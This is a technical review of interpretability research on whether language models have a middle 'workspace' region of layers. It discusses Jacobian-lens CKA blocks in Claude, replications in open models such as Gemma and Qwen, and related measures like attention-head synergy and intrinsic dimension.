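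In the two-number example, the later layers only rotate the activations, so CKA between the middle and last layers is 1, even though the logit lens gives a wrong reading of the middle layer. If changes at some earlier layer could affect only the first number in the final vector, the direction for "spider" at that layer would shrink to zero, and the layer's CKA with the last layer would fall to 0.79.

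This use of CKA can't locate the layers at which a model combines information, because it compares J-lens vectors, which are the same whatever prompt the model is processing. Comparing activations can reveal a step that combines two facts. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens's rankings, 21 came first at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The first two results appear well inside the range marked as the workspace, but neither could affect the CKA matrix.

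A block in this matrix is closer to evidence for a common format, the third meaning of "integrate". If the words keep the same relations to one another over many layers, a later layer could in principle use content in the same way whichever of those layers produced it. But CKA ignores rotation, so the directions may still change from layer to layer within a block.

Comparing J-lens vectors avoids some of the problems with comparing activations. The very large activation at the start of a text isn't one of the items, so it can't dominate the Gram matrix directly. There are also plenty of items, since tokens outnumber dimensions. But J_ℓ is an average, so a few texts or positions with very large Jacobians could still dominate it. Gurnee and colleagues found that using the median across texts instead of the mean made little difference to how well the lens recovered intermediate concepts.

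One cause of similarity between neighbouring layers remains. For a single text, and leaving aside effects on other positions, the chain rule gives

∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ) = ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ+1) · (I + D)

where D is the Jacobian of what the model adds to the residual stream between the two layers. When D is small, the two layers have nearly the same Jacobian. Just as activations resemble those of the layers before them, J-lens vectors resemble those of the layers after them.

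### Three blocks and their names

The CKA matrix for Sonnet 4.5 has an early block covering about the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a small late block. Gurnee and colleagues call these the sensory, workspace and motor layers. They place the workspace at about layers 38 to 92, based on CKA and several other statistics. This range includes 14 of the 25 sampled layers, with nine in the sensory range and two in the motor range.

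The blocks' names come from reasoning about the two ends of the model. At the first layer, the residual stream can hold little besides the identity of the current token, so the J-lens vectors there can't be very meaningful. At the last layer, they must represent the next token. If any block contains representations that are neither a copy of the input nor the coming output, it should be the middle one. This shows where a workspace could be, but the evidence that Claude uses those layers as a workspace comes from separate experiments on reports and ablation.

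The late block is also partly due to how the lens works. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to change the residual stream, so J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix and the J-lens approaches the logit lens. The depth at which this happens is still an empirical result.

### Other statistics at the boundaries

Gurnee and colleagues checked the boundaries with several other measurements, most of which use the J-lens:

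| Measurement | Layers 0–33 | Layers 38–92 | Layers 96–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the next token | Near zero for most of the range | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top word across positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Large | Rises further |
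| Agreement between the J-lens and the logit lens | Almost none | Grows in the second half | Nearly complete |

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which one of the lens's top words matches the model's own prediction. A low score in the middle layers is consistent with the lens's purpose, which is to find words the model represents but is not about to output. The steep rise in accuracy in the last few layers is the main reason for ending the workspace at 92.

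Excess kurtosis shows whether a few words stand out from the rest. For the scores z that the lens gives to all the tokens at one position, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

E[(z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

A normal distribution, which a sum of many small unrelated contributions tends to produce, has an excess kurtosis of 0. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and 25 of them score ten standard deviations above an otherwise normal distribution, the excess kurtosis is just over 4. In Claude, excess kurtosis is near zero for the first third of the layers, as it would be if the lens output were noise, and then rises. Dehaene and Naccache found the spiky distribution intriguing because they think conscious thought in humans relies on discrete symbols. A continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should produce spikes like these.

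Persistence measures how often the same word tops the list at two positions a few tokens apart, compared with how often this happens when the positions are shuffled. It should be high for the topic of a passage and low for anything specific to one token. It falls in the last layers because the next word is usually different at each position.

The number of dimensions and the CKA blocks both describe the same J-lens vectors, so the first is not independent evidence for the second. If the vectors spread evenly over r dimensions in an early layer, and over R dimensions that include those r in a later one, CKA between the two layers is √(r/R). When r is a tenth of R, CKA is at most 0.32. The sharp rise in dimensions at about layer 38 could therefore produce the boundary between the first two blocks by itself.

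Gurnee and colleagues also counted how many J-lens vectors are active at once. They added vectors to a reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. The count is near zero through the first third of the layers and then levels off at about 25. Unlike the CKA matrix, this count depends on the activations. But it also depends on the J-lens, so a lens that failed in the early layers would also produce a count near zero there.

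Comparing the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses, which are built differently, helps a little with this problem. Up to layer 33, no two of the three lenses agree on the top word. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens at these depths, but almost all of its advantage comes from a constant that is the same for every text. So even a linear map trained to predict the output extracted almost nothing useful from the early activations. That makes it less likely that the J-lens alone is at fault. But all three lenses are nearly linear and interpret activations in terms of the vocabulary, so they could all miss content in another format.

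Between layers 38 and 58, the J-lens finds intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From layer 62 to 92, the J-lens and logit lens results converge, while the tuned lens continues to show the eventual output. In the last few layers, the results of all three lenses agree.

The same comparison shows that layers in one CKA block can represent a word in different directions. At about layer 38, the J-lens vector for a word is almost at right angles to the word's logit-lens vector, which is the same at every layer. By layer 58, the average cosine between the two is about 0.7. The cosine between a typical word's J-lens directions at layers 38 and 58 can therefore be at most about 0.7. Weights that read "spider" perfectly at one of these layers would pick it up less strongly at the other, although both are in the workspace range. These layers therefore share a format less closely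 than the word "block" suggests.

### A country between two countries

Nearly all of these measurements depend on the J-lens, so they could all change at layer 38 only because the lens starts to work there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that includes a measurement made without the lens.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries. Instead of the embedding of one country, they gave the model

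(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries and α runs from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the residual stream at the mixed token in every sampled layer.

For each layer they then measured how far the activation had moved from the one for pure B towards the one for pure A:

s(α) = (h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

Here h_α is the activation for the mixture, h_0 is the activation for pure B in the same sentence, and h_1 is the activation for pure A. The value of s is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed the mixture along unchanged, s would equal α.

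In the early layers, s follows α fairly closely. From about layer 38, it stays near 0 until α reaches a threshold and then jumps to near 1. The model now represents one country, even though the input was a mixture. The formula for s uses only Claude's activations, not the Jacobian or vocabulary, so a fault in the lens can't explain the change. This makes the experiment the best evidence that something in the model changes near the start of the supposed workspace.

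The change is more gradual than a single boundary suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much α has to increase for s to go from 10% to 90%. This transition width would be 0.8 if a layer passed the mixture along unchanged. It falls steeply between about layers 21 and 42, a range covering a fifth of the model's depth, and layer 38 is near the end of it. They split each activation into the part along the two countries' J-lens vectors and a remainder without its J-space component. The transition narrows at somewhat earlier layers in the J-lens part.

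The most ambiguous mixtures take longer to resolve. For each pair of countries, these are the mixtures at the value of α where the average response favored neither country. In the early layers, s was near 0.5 on most of these trials. About halfway through the model, s was near 0 or 1 on most trials for the J-lens part, but still near 0.5 on many trials for the remainder. By the middle of the workspace, the values for both parts had split into two groups.

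These trials also give a little evidence of integration in the sense of pooling. Claude computes the same activations each time it gets the same input, so if two trials use the same pair of countries and the same α but end in different countries, the difference must come from the sentences. The words before the gap therefore help determine how the model interprets the mixture.

The J-lens gave a less clear result. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers, but with a balanced mixture of two countries, neither name appeared until about layer 38. So the lens can read some content in the early layers, at least when that content is the identity of the current token. In this experiment, layer 38 is the point by which the model has mostly resolved an ambiguity.

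The result could also be explained without a workspace. A vector halfway between those for two countries does not arise from ordinary text, and the network may move it towards a familiar one because the later layers work better on familiar inputs. Janiak and colleagues, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, had found that middle-layer representations form stable regions with sharp boundaries when the input changes gradually. Correcting unfamiliar inputs could produce such boundaries whether or not the corrected vectors then became available to many other computations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the location of the boundary than for the name "workspace".

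### Is this ignition?

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, information enters the workspace through ignition, which Dehaene and Naccache describe as a sudden, self-amplifying change in brain activity that begins about 250 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something. The activity spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other regions and then persists. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness produces only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. A stimulus exactly at the threshold ignites the workspace on some trials and not on others, so the responses form two separate groups.

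In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude. They proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If there is ignition, the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. They also suggested repeating the test exactly at the threshold to look for two groups of responses.

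After that draft, Gurnee and colleagues added the analysis with mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache responded with a note accepting that the initial layers represent the ambiguity and that the J-space then moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility.

The new experiment still differs somewhat from the one they proposed. It varies which country the input resembles, but the model can always settle on some country. In their test, the stimulus could also be too weak to enter the workspace at all, as happens when a person is shown a subliminal image. Without such a condition, we can't tell whether Claude has a threshold for entry or only a sharp boundary between two contents that would both enter.

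Ignition should also involve competition, since a workspace with limited room can't admit everything at once. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. The arithmetic answer came near the top of the lens's list at some point in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude only had to do the arithmetic. When either the fruit or the answer appeared at a token, the other seldom did. But when Claude had to think about two concepts, such as fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the system has limited capacity, but that its limits may differ from those of the human workspace.

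During ignition in the brain, activity circulates between regions and sustains itself. This has no direct counterpart in a transformer, which passes each token through its layers once, though Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers might play a similar role. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed corresponds to the sharp, competitive entry into the workspace seen in the brain.

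### How firm are the boundaries?

Gurnee and colleagues warn that sampling only 25 layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are. The workspace could start anywhere between the samples at 33 and 38, about 4% of the model's depth apart. In some models they examined, the transition was more gradual or the blocks contained sub-blocks.

The boundary at layer 92 is partly post hoc, because the researchers chose it after looking at the statistics and without a definition that separates a workspace representation from a motor one. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens at layer 92, just before Claude said it. This could be the content of a thought or preparation for saying the word. Predictions of the next token also sometimes appear earlier in the workspace range.

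CKA doesn't show whether the early layers lack content that Claude could report or whether the lens fails to read it. The lens could miss such content because it averages over texts. For example, a direction in an early layer might make "spider" more likely in half of all texts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half, because later layers use the content differently. Its average effect would be zero, although the model uses it every time. Content in early layers passes through more of these context-dependent steps, so much of it could disappear from the average. The remaining J-lens vectors would then span few dimensions and resemble one another from layer to layer, as they do in Claude's early block.

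Nanda is persuaded that language models have an internal space for intermediate results. He is not convinced of every detail the study gives about its structure, including its layers, and suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or may not hold in other models.

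## Do the same layer regions appear in other models?

Claude's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic have looked for its three regions in open models. Most tested only the Jacobian lens and did not check the boundaries between regions.

| Model | Method | Result | Tested the boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | CKA of J-lens vectors | Three blocks, first boundary at layer 25 | Yes |
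| Qwen 3.6 27B | CKA of J-lens vectors | Four or five overlapping bands | Yes |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Counts of J-lens words by layer | Unspoken words mostly from layer 24 | Yes, without CKA |
| Inkling (about 950B) | CKA of J-lens vectors, all layers | Matrix and blocks released as data | Yes |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | Word counts, interventions | One band in each loop | Yes, without CKA |
| Huginn-0125 (3.5B, looped) | Word counts, interventions | No fixed band | Yes, without CKA |
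| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 7B), Gemma 2 (9B) | Next-token agreement by depth | Three zones | Only indirectly |
| 23 models (160M to 32B) | CKA between models | Agreement rises with depth | No |
| GPT-2 (124M, 355M) | Prediction of next and later tokens | J-lens loses to the logit lens | No, lens only |
| Gemma-3-4B | One prompt | "Spiders" on top at layers 22–24 of 34 | No, lens only |

### Gemma-4-31B has three blocks, but the first may be spurious

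The closest replication of the CKA analysis of Claude is a forum post that its author describes as about 30% complete. The author computed J-lens vectors for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and compared its layers with linear CKA. The matrix had an early block, a long middle block and a very short late block. The first boundary fell at layer 25 of 60, or 42% of the way through, compared with about 38% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

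The author built a second matrix. Let A be the table of a layer's J-lens vectors, with one row per word. The analysis of Claude compares layers using AAᵀ, which contains the similarities between words. The second matrix is built by comparing layers using AᵀA, which shows which directions in the residual stream most influence the output. Unlike AAᵀ, AᵀA changes if the activations rotate between two layers. In Gemma the two matrices mostly agreed, except near the start, so the layers of its middle block seem to use largely the same directions, which Claude's matrix cannot show.

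The author's first matrix was wrong because it left out part of the final normalization. Before the unembedding, Gemma rescales the last vector and multiplies each of its dimensions, or channels, by a learned gain. To save computation, the author took the Jacobian only up to the last vector before this step, then multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. This skipped the gain, which in Gemma 4 shrinks some channels about 30 times as much as others.

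If the gain shrinks a direction 30-fold, activations have to move 30 times as far along it to have the same effect on the output. Leaving out the gain therefore makes this movement look 30 times too large, enough to dominate the CKA score. In the faulty version, which left out the gain, a few such directions accounted for nearly all the variance, yet steering the model along them had little effect on its text. Including the gain produced the three blocks, and deleting the eight largest channels had roughly the same effect.

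The author suspects that another choice of metric explains why the early layers still look alike. Nearly all the leading directions in those layers raised the scores of a huge number of tokens by a tiny amount, including many tokens that never appeared in the author's test corpus. CKA gives every token's score equal weight. If δ is a small change in the scores, the output distribution p changes by about

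KL ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The variance weights each token by its probability, so it matches CKA's equal weighting only if all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose one direction adds 1 to the scores of 100,000 tokens that together have a 0.01% chance of coming next, and another adds 10 to the scores of ten tokens that together have a 50% chance. The first effect is 100 times as large as the second when measured by the sum of squared changes, but the second is about 250,000 times as large as the first when measured by the variance weighted by token probability. Early layers could therefore score as similar on the sum of squared changes because they all change the scores of the same irrelevant tokens.

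The author concludes that Gemma's early block is spurious and expects that Claude's is too, but cannot check Claude's. The argument for Gemma is good but untested, because the author used the new metric to find steering directions and did not recompute the matrix with it. If the author is right, layer 25 could still mark the start of the middle block, but the layers before it would not form a separate region.

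The strongest steering direction at layer 30, one of the middle layers, moved Gemma's text between personal, British-sounding narrative and business prose. Given the start of an encyclopedia entry about an English village, Gemma wrote about a manor and its lords when steered one way, and about new homes and businesses when steered the other. The second direction ran from childlike, casual language to bureaucratic language. Both directions concern the kind of document rather than any particular word, which fits the idea that the middle layers contain abstract content, though two directions from one layer are a small sample.

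### Qwen 3.6 27B has bands inside its middle region

Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, describes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 64-layer open model. They fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, compared with 1,000 for Claude. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports that the CKA matrix had squares somewhat like Claude's but notably less clean. The workspace range looked to him like two or three overlapping bands, making four or five bands in the whole model.

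The behavioral results were mixed. Swapping concepts had only a weak effect on what the model reported. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, replacing the final answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate concept, so Qwen showed no sign of the two-stage order found in Claude. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy because they used pairs that are closely related in the model, such as France and Paris. He also thinks the failures could come from experimenter error or a weaker model. The team fitted a lens to the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B using four texts and it did reasonably well, but this tested only the lens.

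Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied the same 27B model using 1,000 texts and a different method. They broke each activation into up to 25 J-lens vectors and counted those with large enough coefficients. When they asked Qwen what the largest land animal eats, related words that it never wrote, such as "food" and "tree", were absent below layer 20 (31% of the way through the model) and common from layer 24 (38%) to layer 48. This content begins at about the same relative depth as Claude's workspace.

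The end of the range is harder to locate. On the animal prompt, unspoken words were still present after layer 55. On a prompt about sport, they were absent from the last eight layers, while words that Qwen later wrote remained. These absences also depend on the cutoff for coefficients. Without this cutoff, the method finds words at every depth, because it always selects some vectors, even if they explain very little. In Qwen, 50 vectors explained only 4.3% of the variation on average.

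Wang and Reid also repeated on Qwen the test that gave the best evidence for the first boundary in Claude, in which two inputs are blended. In Qwen's middle layers, the transition from one interpretation to the other had a width of 0.10, compared with the 0.8 expected if the layers passed the blend along unchanged. This supports a region that resolves ambiguities, but a width measured within the middle layers does not show where that region starts or ends.

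The largest open model with a published matrix is Inkling, which has 66 layers and about 950 billion parameters. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides a matrix for the first 65 layers, with blocks found by an algorithm, but its written summary does not give their locations. It also provides a check on noise: two lenses fitted on separate sets of 125 texts had a median CKA of 0.997 when compared layer by layer.

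### Small models

The J-lens failed most clearly in a test on GPT-2, also published as a forum post. The test used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model itself predicted. The J-lens did better at none of the 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where its rank was 220 and the logit lens's was 221. It also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which should have been its strength. Refitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

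This counts against the J-lens as a predictor in small models but provides little evidence about the regions. The test did not measure whether either lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept, such as "spider". The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. In the small model, it ranked the predicted token between 1st and 43rd at every layer tested, so the J-lens had little change of direction between layers to correct.

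*JLence*, a public code repository, has more encouraging results from Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. It plots how often each lens's top word matches the model's prediction, and reports three zones in which the match rate is near zero, then rises slowly, then rises steeply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens in the middle layers. At layer 19 of the 7B version, the J-lens matched the model's prediction 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens held a similar lead through layers 19 to 26 of 42.

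As in Claude, that curve is a weak test of boundaries. It is bound to rise somewhat at the end, and a lens that failed in the early layers would also score near zero there.

The intermediate concepts are better evidence that the J-lens reads something in the middle layers. *JLence* reports that, on a prompt asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of Gemma-2-9B, with "France" close behind. The logit lens did not do so until layer 31.

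However, the interventions did not reproduce Claude's separation between flexible and automatic uses of a concept. After a swap from Spanish to French, the models named French as the language but also continued the passage in French. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the 40 strongest J-lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6%, while removing random directions reduced it by 31.8%. *JLence* attributes this to scale, but its experiment also removed one fixed set of directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the active ones for each input. In any case, a model can show three zones in its lens readings without performing the functions that led Anthropic to call the middle one a workspace.

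The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) tests one prompt on Gemma-3-4B. "Spiders" first appeared in the lens's output at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. Layer 21 is 62% of the way through the model, but one prompt isn't enough to establish where a region begins.

Researchers could test many more models with existing lenses. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models, offers lenses for 36 models up to Llama 70B in size. It notes that swaps in small models easily overshoot unless users select fewer layers. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle released five more lenses, four for versions of Gemma 4 and one for Qwen 3.6 27B. Neither release locates the layer regions in the models it covers.

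### When a model reuses its layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on each token. If the middle region depends on particular weights, it should appear in every loop. If it depends on total depth, it should appear only once, in the middle of the whole computation.

Wang and Reid tested two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 steps, and is trained so that the state at the end of every loop can be read as a prediction. In all four loops, J-lens words were more frequent in layers 24 to 40 than in the other layers. The difference was modest. In the last loop, there were 22.3 words per layer inside this band and 16.6 outside it.

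Later loops recomputed the content rather than just copying it from earlier ones. When asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, Ouro represented words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second. Wang and Reid then repeated the Claude study's 192 trials in which one concept replaces another. Making the replacement in the second loop alone produced the expected answer in only 21% of trials, because later loops partly restored the original answer. Making it in loops two to four raised the rate to 38%, close to Qwen's 42% and Claude's 40%.

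The cosine similarity between the Jacobians of two steps in Ouro fell smoothly with distance, from 0.989 for neighbouring steps to 0.087 for steps 190 apart, with no blocks at the loop boundaries. Cosine similarity is a simpler measure than CKA, and these Jacobians all ran to the end of the model. With that endpoint, the lens found only punctuation in the first three loops. Still, a smooth similarity matrix does not rule out bands that other methods can find.

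Huginn-0125 has no fixed band. It repeats a core of four layers up to a set number of times (16 here), between two opening and two closing layers. Each lens could read content only within one or two repetitions of the layer it was fitted to predict. With a separate lens for every repetition, the number of words read stayed roughly level through most of the core and jumped in the closing layers. With an earlier set of four lenses, content seemed to build up with depth and 32 of 67 layers seemed empty, but only because some layers were further from their lens's target.

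Claude's lens has a single target near the end of the model, so early layers could also look empty because they are far from the target. In Qwen, Wang and Reid could still recover "Italy" 39 layers from the target, roughly the distance from the start of its band to the end of the model. The lens therefore works as far back as the start of the band, but it may not work in earlier layers.

### Do different models arrange words in the same way?

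Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used debiased CKA to compare J-lens vectors for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families, with the final gain included. For pairs of models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of depth. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

Some of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrices alone, which scored 0.64. The first layers scored lower than that. This would be expected if the J-lens works poorly on early layers, but it could also mean that models process their input differently.

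Murphy and Brostow also fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer directions for 300 other words. Steering the second model with a rotated direction changed other words' scores in much the same pattern as steering it with its own direction. The rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers. So the arrangement of words in these layers is shared widely enough that Claude probably has a similar one.

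The study compares layers at equal relative depth in different models, not layers within one model, so it does not test the three regions. The scores rise steadily with depth, without a sudden jump, but averaging over 207 pairs would blur boundaries that fall at different depths.

### Why the results differ

Scale probably explains some of the failures in the smallest models. The J-lens overtook the logit lens between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in Qwen 2.5, and Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between models grew up to about 1 billion parameters and levelled off. But GPT-2 medium did not do meaningfully better than GPT-2 small, and Ouro nearly matched a model ten times its size on concept swaps. A control in *JLence* also failed to improve steadily with scale. Replacing "France" with "China" should not affect answers to questions about Germany, but it did in the 1.5B Qwen model and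 in Gemma-2-9B, though not in the 7B Qwen model.

Architecture and training also matter, as Ouro and Huginn show. Gemma 3 also agreed less with other model families in Murphy and Brostow's comparison, at 0.66 to 0.71. An uneven gain can't explain this, because their comparison included the gain.

The number of texts seems to matter least in the lens recipe. Inkling's two half-lenses were nearly identical, and Nanda notes that ten texts worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's tests. This stability doesn't show that the matrix is right, since a few oversized directions would also be stable. By contrast, leaving out the first 32 positions of each text in GPT-2 small improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still did worse than the logit lens. In Gemma 4, leaving out the gain ruined the matrix.

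Anthropic sampled only 25 layers of Claude, which could make its blocks look cleaner than Qwen's but probably didn't hide bands as wide as Qwen's. If three equal bands spanned 38% to 92% of the model's depth, each would cover about 18% of the depth and include four or five sampled layers. Either Claude lacks such bands or they are too faint to stand out.

The lens also favors directions along which small changes grow through the layers, stay roughly constant across token positions and behave consistently in different texts, as Ostrow (2026) shows in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Gurnee and colleagues used persistence across positions as one of the statistics to mark out the workspace, so some of that persistence may come from which directions the lens selects. A model that held intermediate results in a less consistent form could look as if it had no workspace.

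### What this means for Claude

The open models support Claude's first boundary most strongly. Gemma's matrix changes at 42% of depth, and unspoken words become common in Qwen between 31% and 38%, close to Claude's 38%. The objection to Gemma's early block does not apply to the blended-country test in Claude, because that test doesn't depend on the vocabulary. There is much less support for a second boundary at 92% or for a single uniform block between the two boundaries.

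The early block is the most doubtful of the three. Gurnee and colleagues write the J-lens vectors as W_U J_ℓ, with no separate term for the gain, though researchers often fold the gain into W_U. If they left the gain out, and Claude's gain is as uneven as Gemma's, the matrix could be badly distorted. The clean blocks in Claude's matrix make an error that large unlikely, but they don't resolve the objection about irrelevant tokens, because Gemma's three blocks appeared after the author corrected the gain. Anthropic could test that objection by recomputing Claude's matrix with each token weighted by how likely the model is to produce it.

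## Do other measures and interventions pick out the same middle layers?

Most of the evidence for a special middle region comes from CKA or the J-lens, so a flaw in either method could by itself make the region appear. Other researchers have used neither method. Some measured how attention heads depend on one another or how many dimensions the activations fill, and others deleted, swapped or repeated layers. The middle layers also stand out under most of these methods, but where the region begins and ends varies by method.

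### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues came closest to measuring integration directly. They looked for synergy, the information about a target that two sources provide only in combination, and redundancy, the information available from either source alone. The standard example of synergy is XOR ("exclusive or"), a logical operation that outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the bits are random, neither predicts the output alone, but the two together do, as with the earlier pair of coins. If each input were instead a copy of the output, all the information would be redundant.

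The sources in this study were attention heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to story writing, and recorded the strength of each head's output (the length of its output vector) at each of 100 generated tokens. For each pair of heads, they measured how much the two strengths at one token reveal about the two strengths at the next:

I(X₁(t), X₂(t); X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1))

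They split this quantity into 16 parts, because each of the four kinds of information (redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic) can turn into any of the four at the next token. They kept two parts, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. As an example of lasting synergy, suppose each head is strong or weak at random, but two heads that match at one token always match at the next. Neither head predicts anything alone, but together they predict whether they will match at the next token.

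Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite sends each token through a few of many small MLPs called experts, and comparing these experts instead of heads showed the same pattern. The researchers call the middle layers a "synergistic core" but don't specify where it starts or ends. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

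This measure of synergy reduces each head's strength to a single number, so a head that fetches "spider" looks the same as one that fetches "ant" equally strongly. The heads' activity is also used to predict their own future activity, rather than an answer such as "8". High synergy shows that heads vary together in a way that no single head reveals, but it doesn't show that they combine facts from the prompt. And because the score is a difference of ranks, some layers will score highest even if synergy hardly varies between layers.

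Riedl and Rosas (Rosas is also an author of the synergy study) note that it covers only pairs, so it misses anything that three or more heads hold jointly. A full decomposition becomes intractable at six sources. They also warn about the common rule that sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. It suits normally distributed variables, but elsewhere it gives only an upper limit. For a single target Y, rearranging the equations of the decomposition gives

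Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red

so any overestimate of redundancy raises the synergy by the same amount.

The interventions are better evidence that these heads matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model on the same text. In all the models they tested, this changed the probabilities more than switching off heads in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

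The random heads came from all over the model, so these tests can't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of being in the middle. Separating them would require comparing heads with high and low synergy in the same layer. This matters less for locating a region, because the middle layers' heads are important under either explanation.

A training experiment gave a similar result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, to update only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training the most synergistic half gave MATH scores about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half, and about 5 standard deviations higher than training the most redundant half. Each condition had only five runs. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

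### Do the middle layers compress or expand?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely a layer's activations spread over different directions. They used matrix-based entropy, which they calculate from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the Gram matrix:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Each pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along one direction. The entropy is high when the shares are equal and low when a few directions have most of the total. In the earlier four-prompt example, the layer that holds the creature and the body part at equal strength has an entropy of 1 bit. Tripling the strength of the body part reduces it to 0.47 bits.

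Skean and colleagues computed entropy over the tokens of single prompts and found that it dropped in the middle layers of models that generate text from left to right, a pattern they call a "compression valley". The drop was much milder in BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Image models that generate an image piece by piece had the same valley, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective rather than to language.

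The entropy valley is weak independent evidence for the CKA blocks, because both measures start from the Gram matrix and the massive activation on the first token distorts both. That activation caused the collapse in entropy in Llama 3 8B.

Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's activations are, which avoids this problem. They used the activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a model with a different architecture. The last layer is easy to beat, though, because it has to help predict the next token. Earlier layers may also have assembled the content that makes a middle layer useful.

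Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises in much the same part of the model. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. For example, points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire occupies three-dimensional space.

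The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so including twice as many neighbours means increasing the distance by a factor of about 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions. For each text, Cheng and colleagues divided the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to its k-th, then found the dimension that best fits these ratios over all the texts.

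The study used five models with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, and measured last-token activations for 20-token passages from three collections of text. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, although each activation has 4,096 entries. In Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, a peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or about 20% to 63% of the way through. In OPT the peak came much later, from layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its first.

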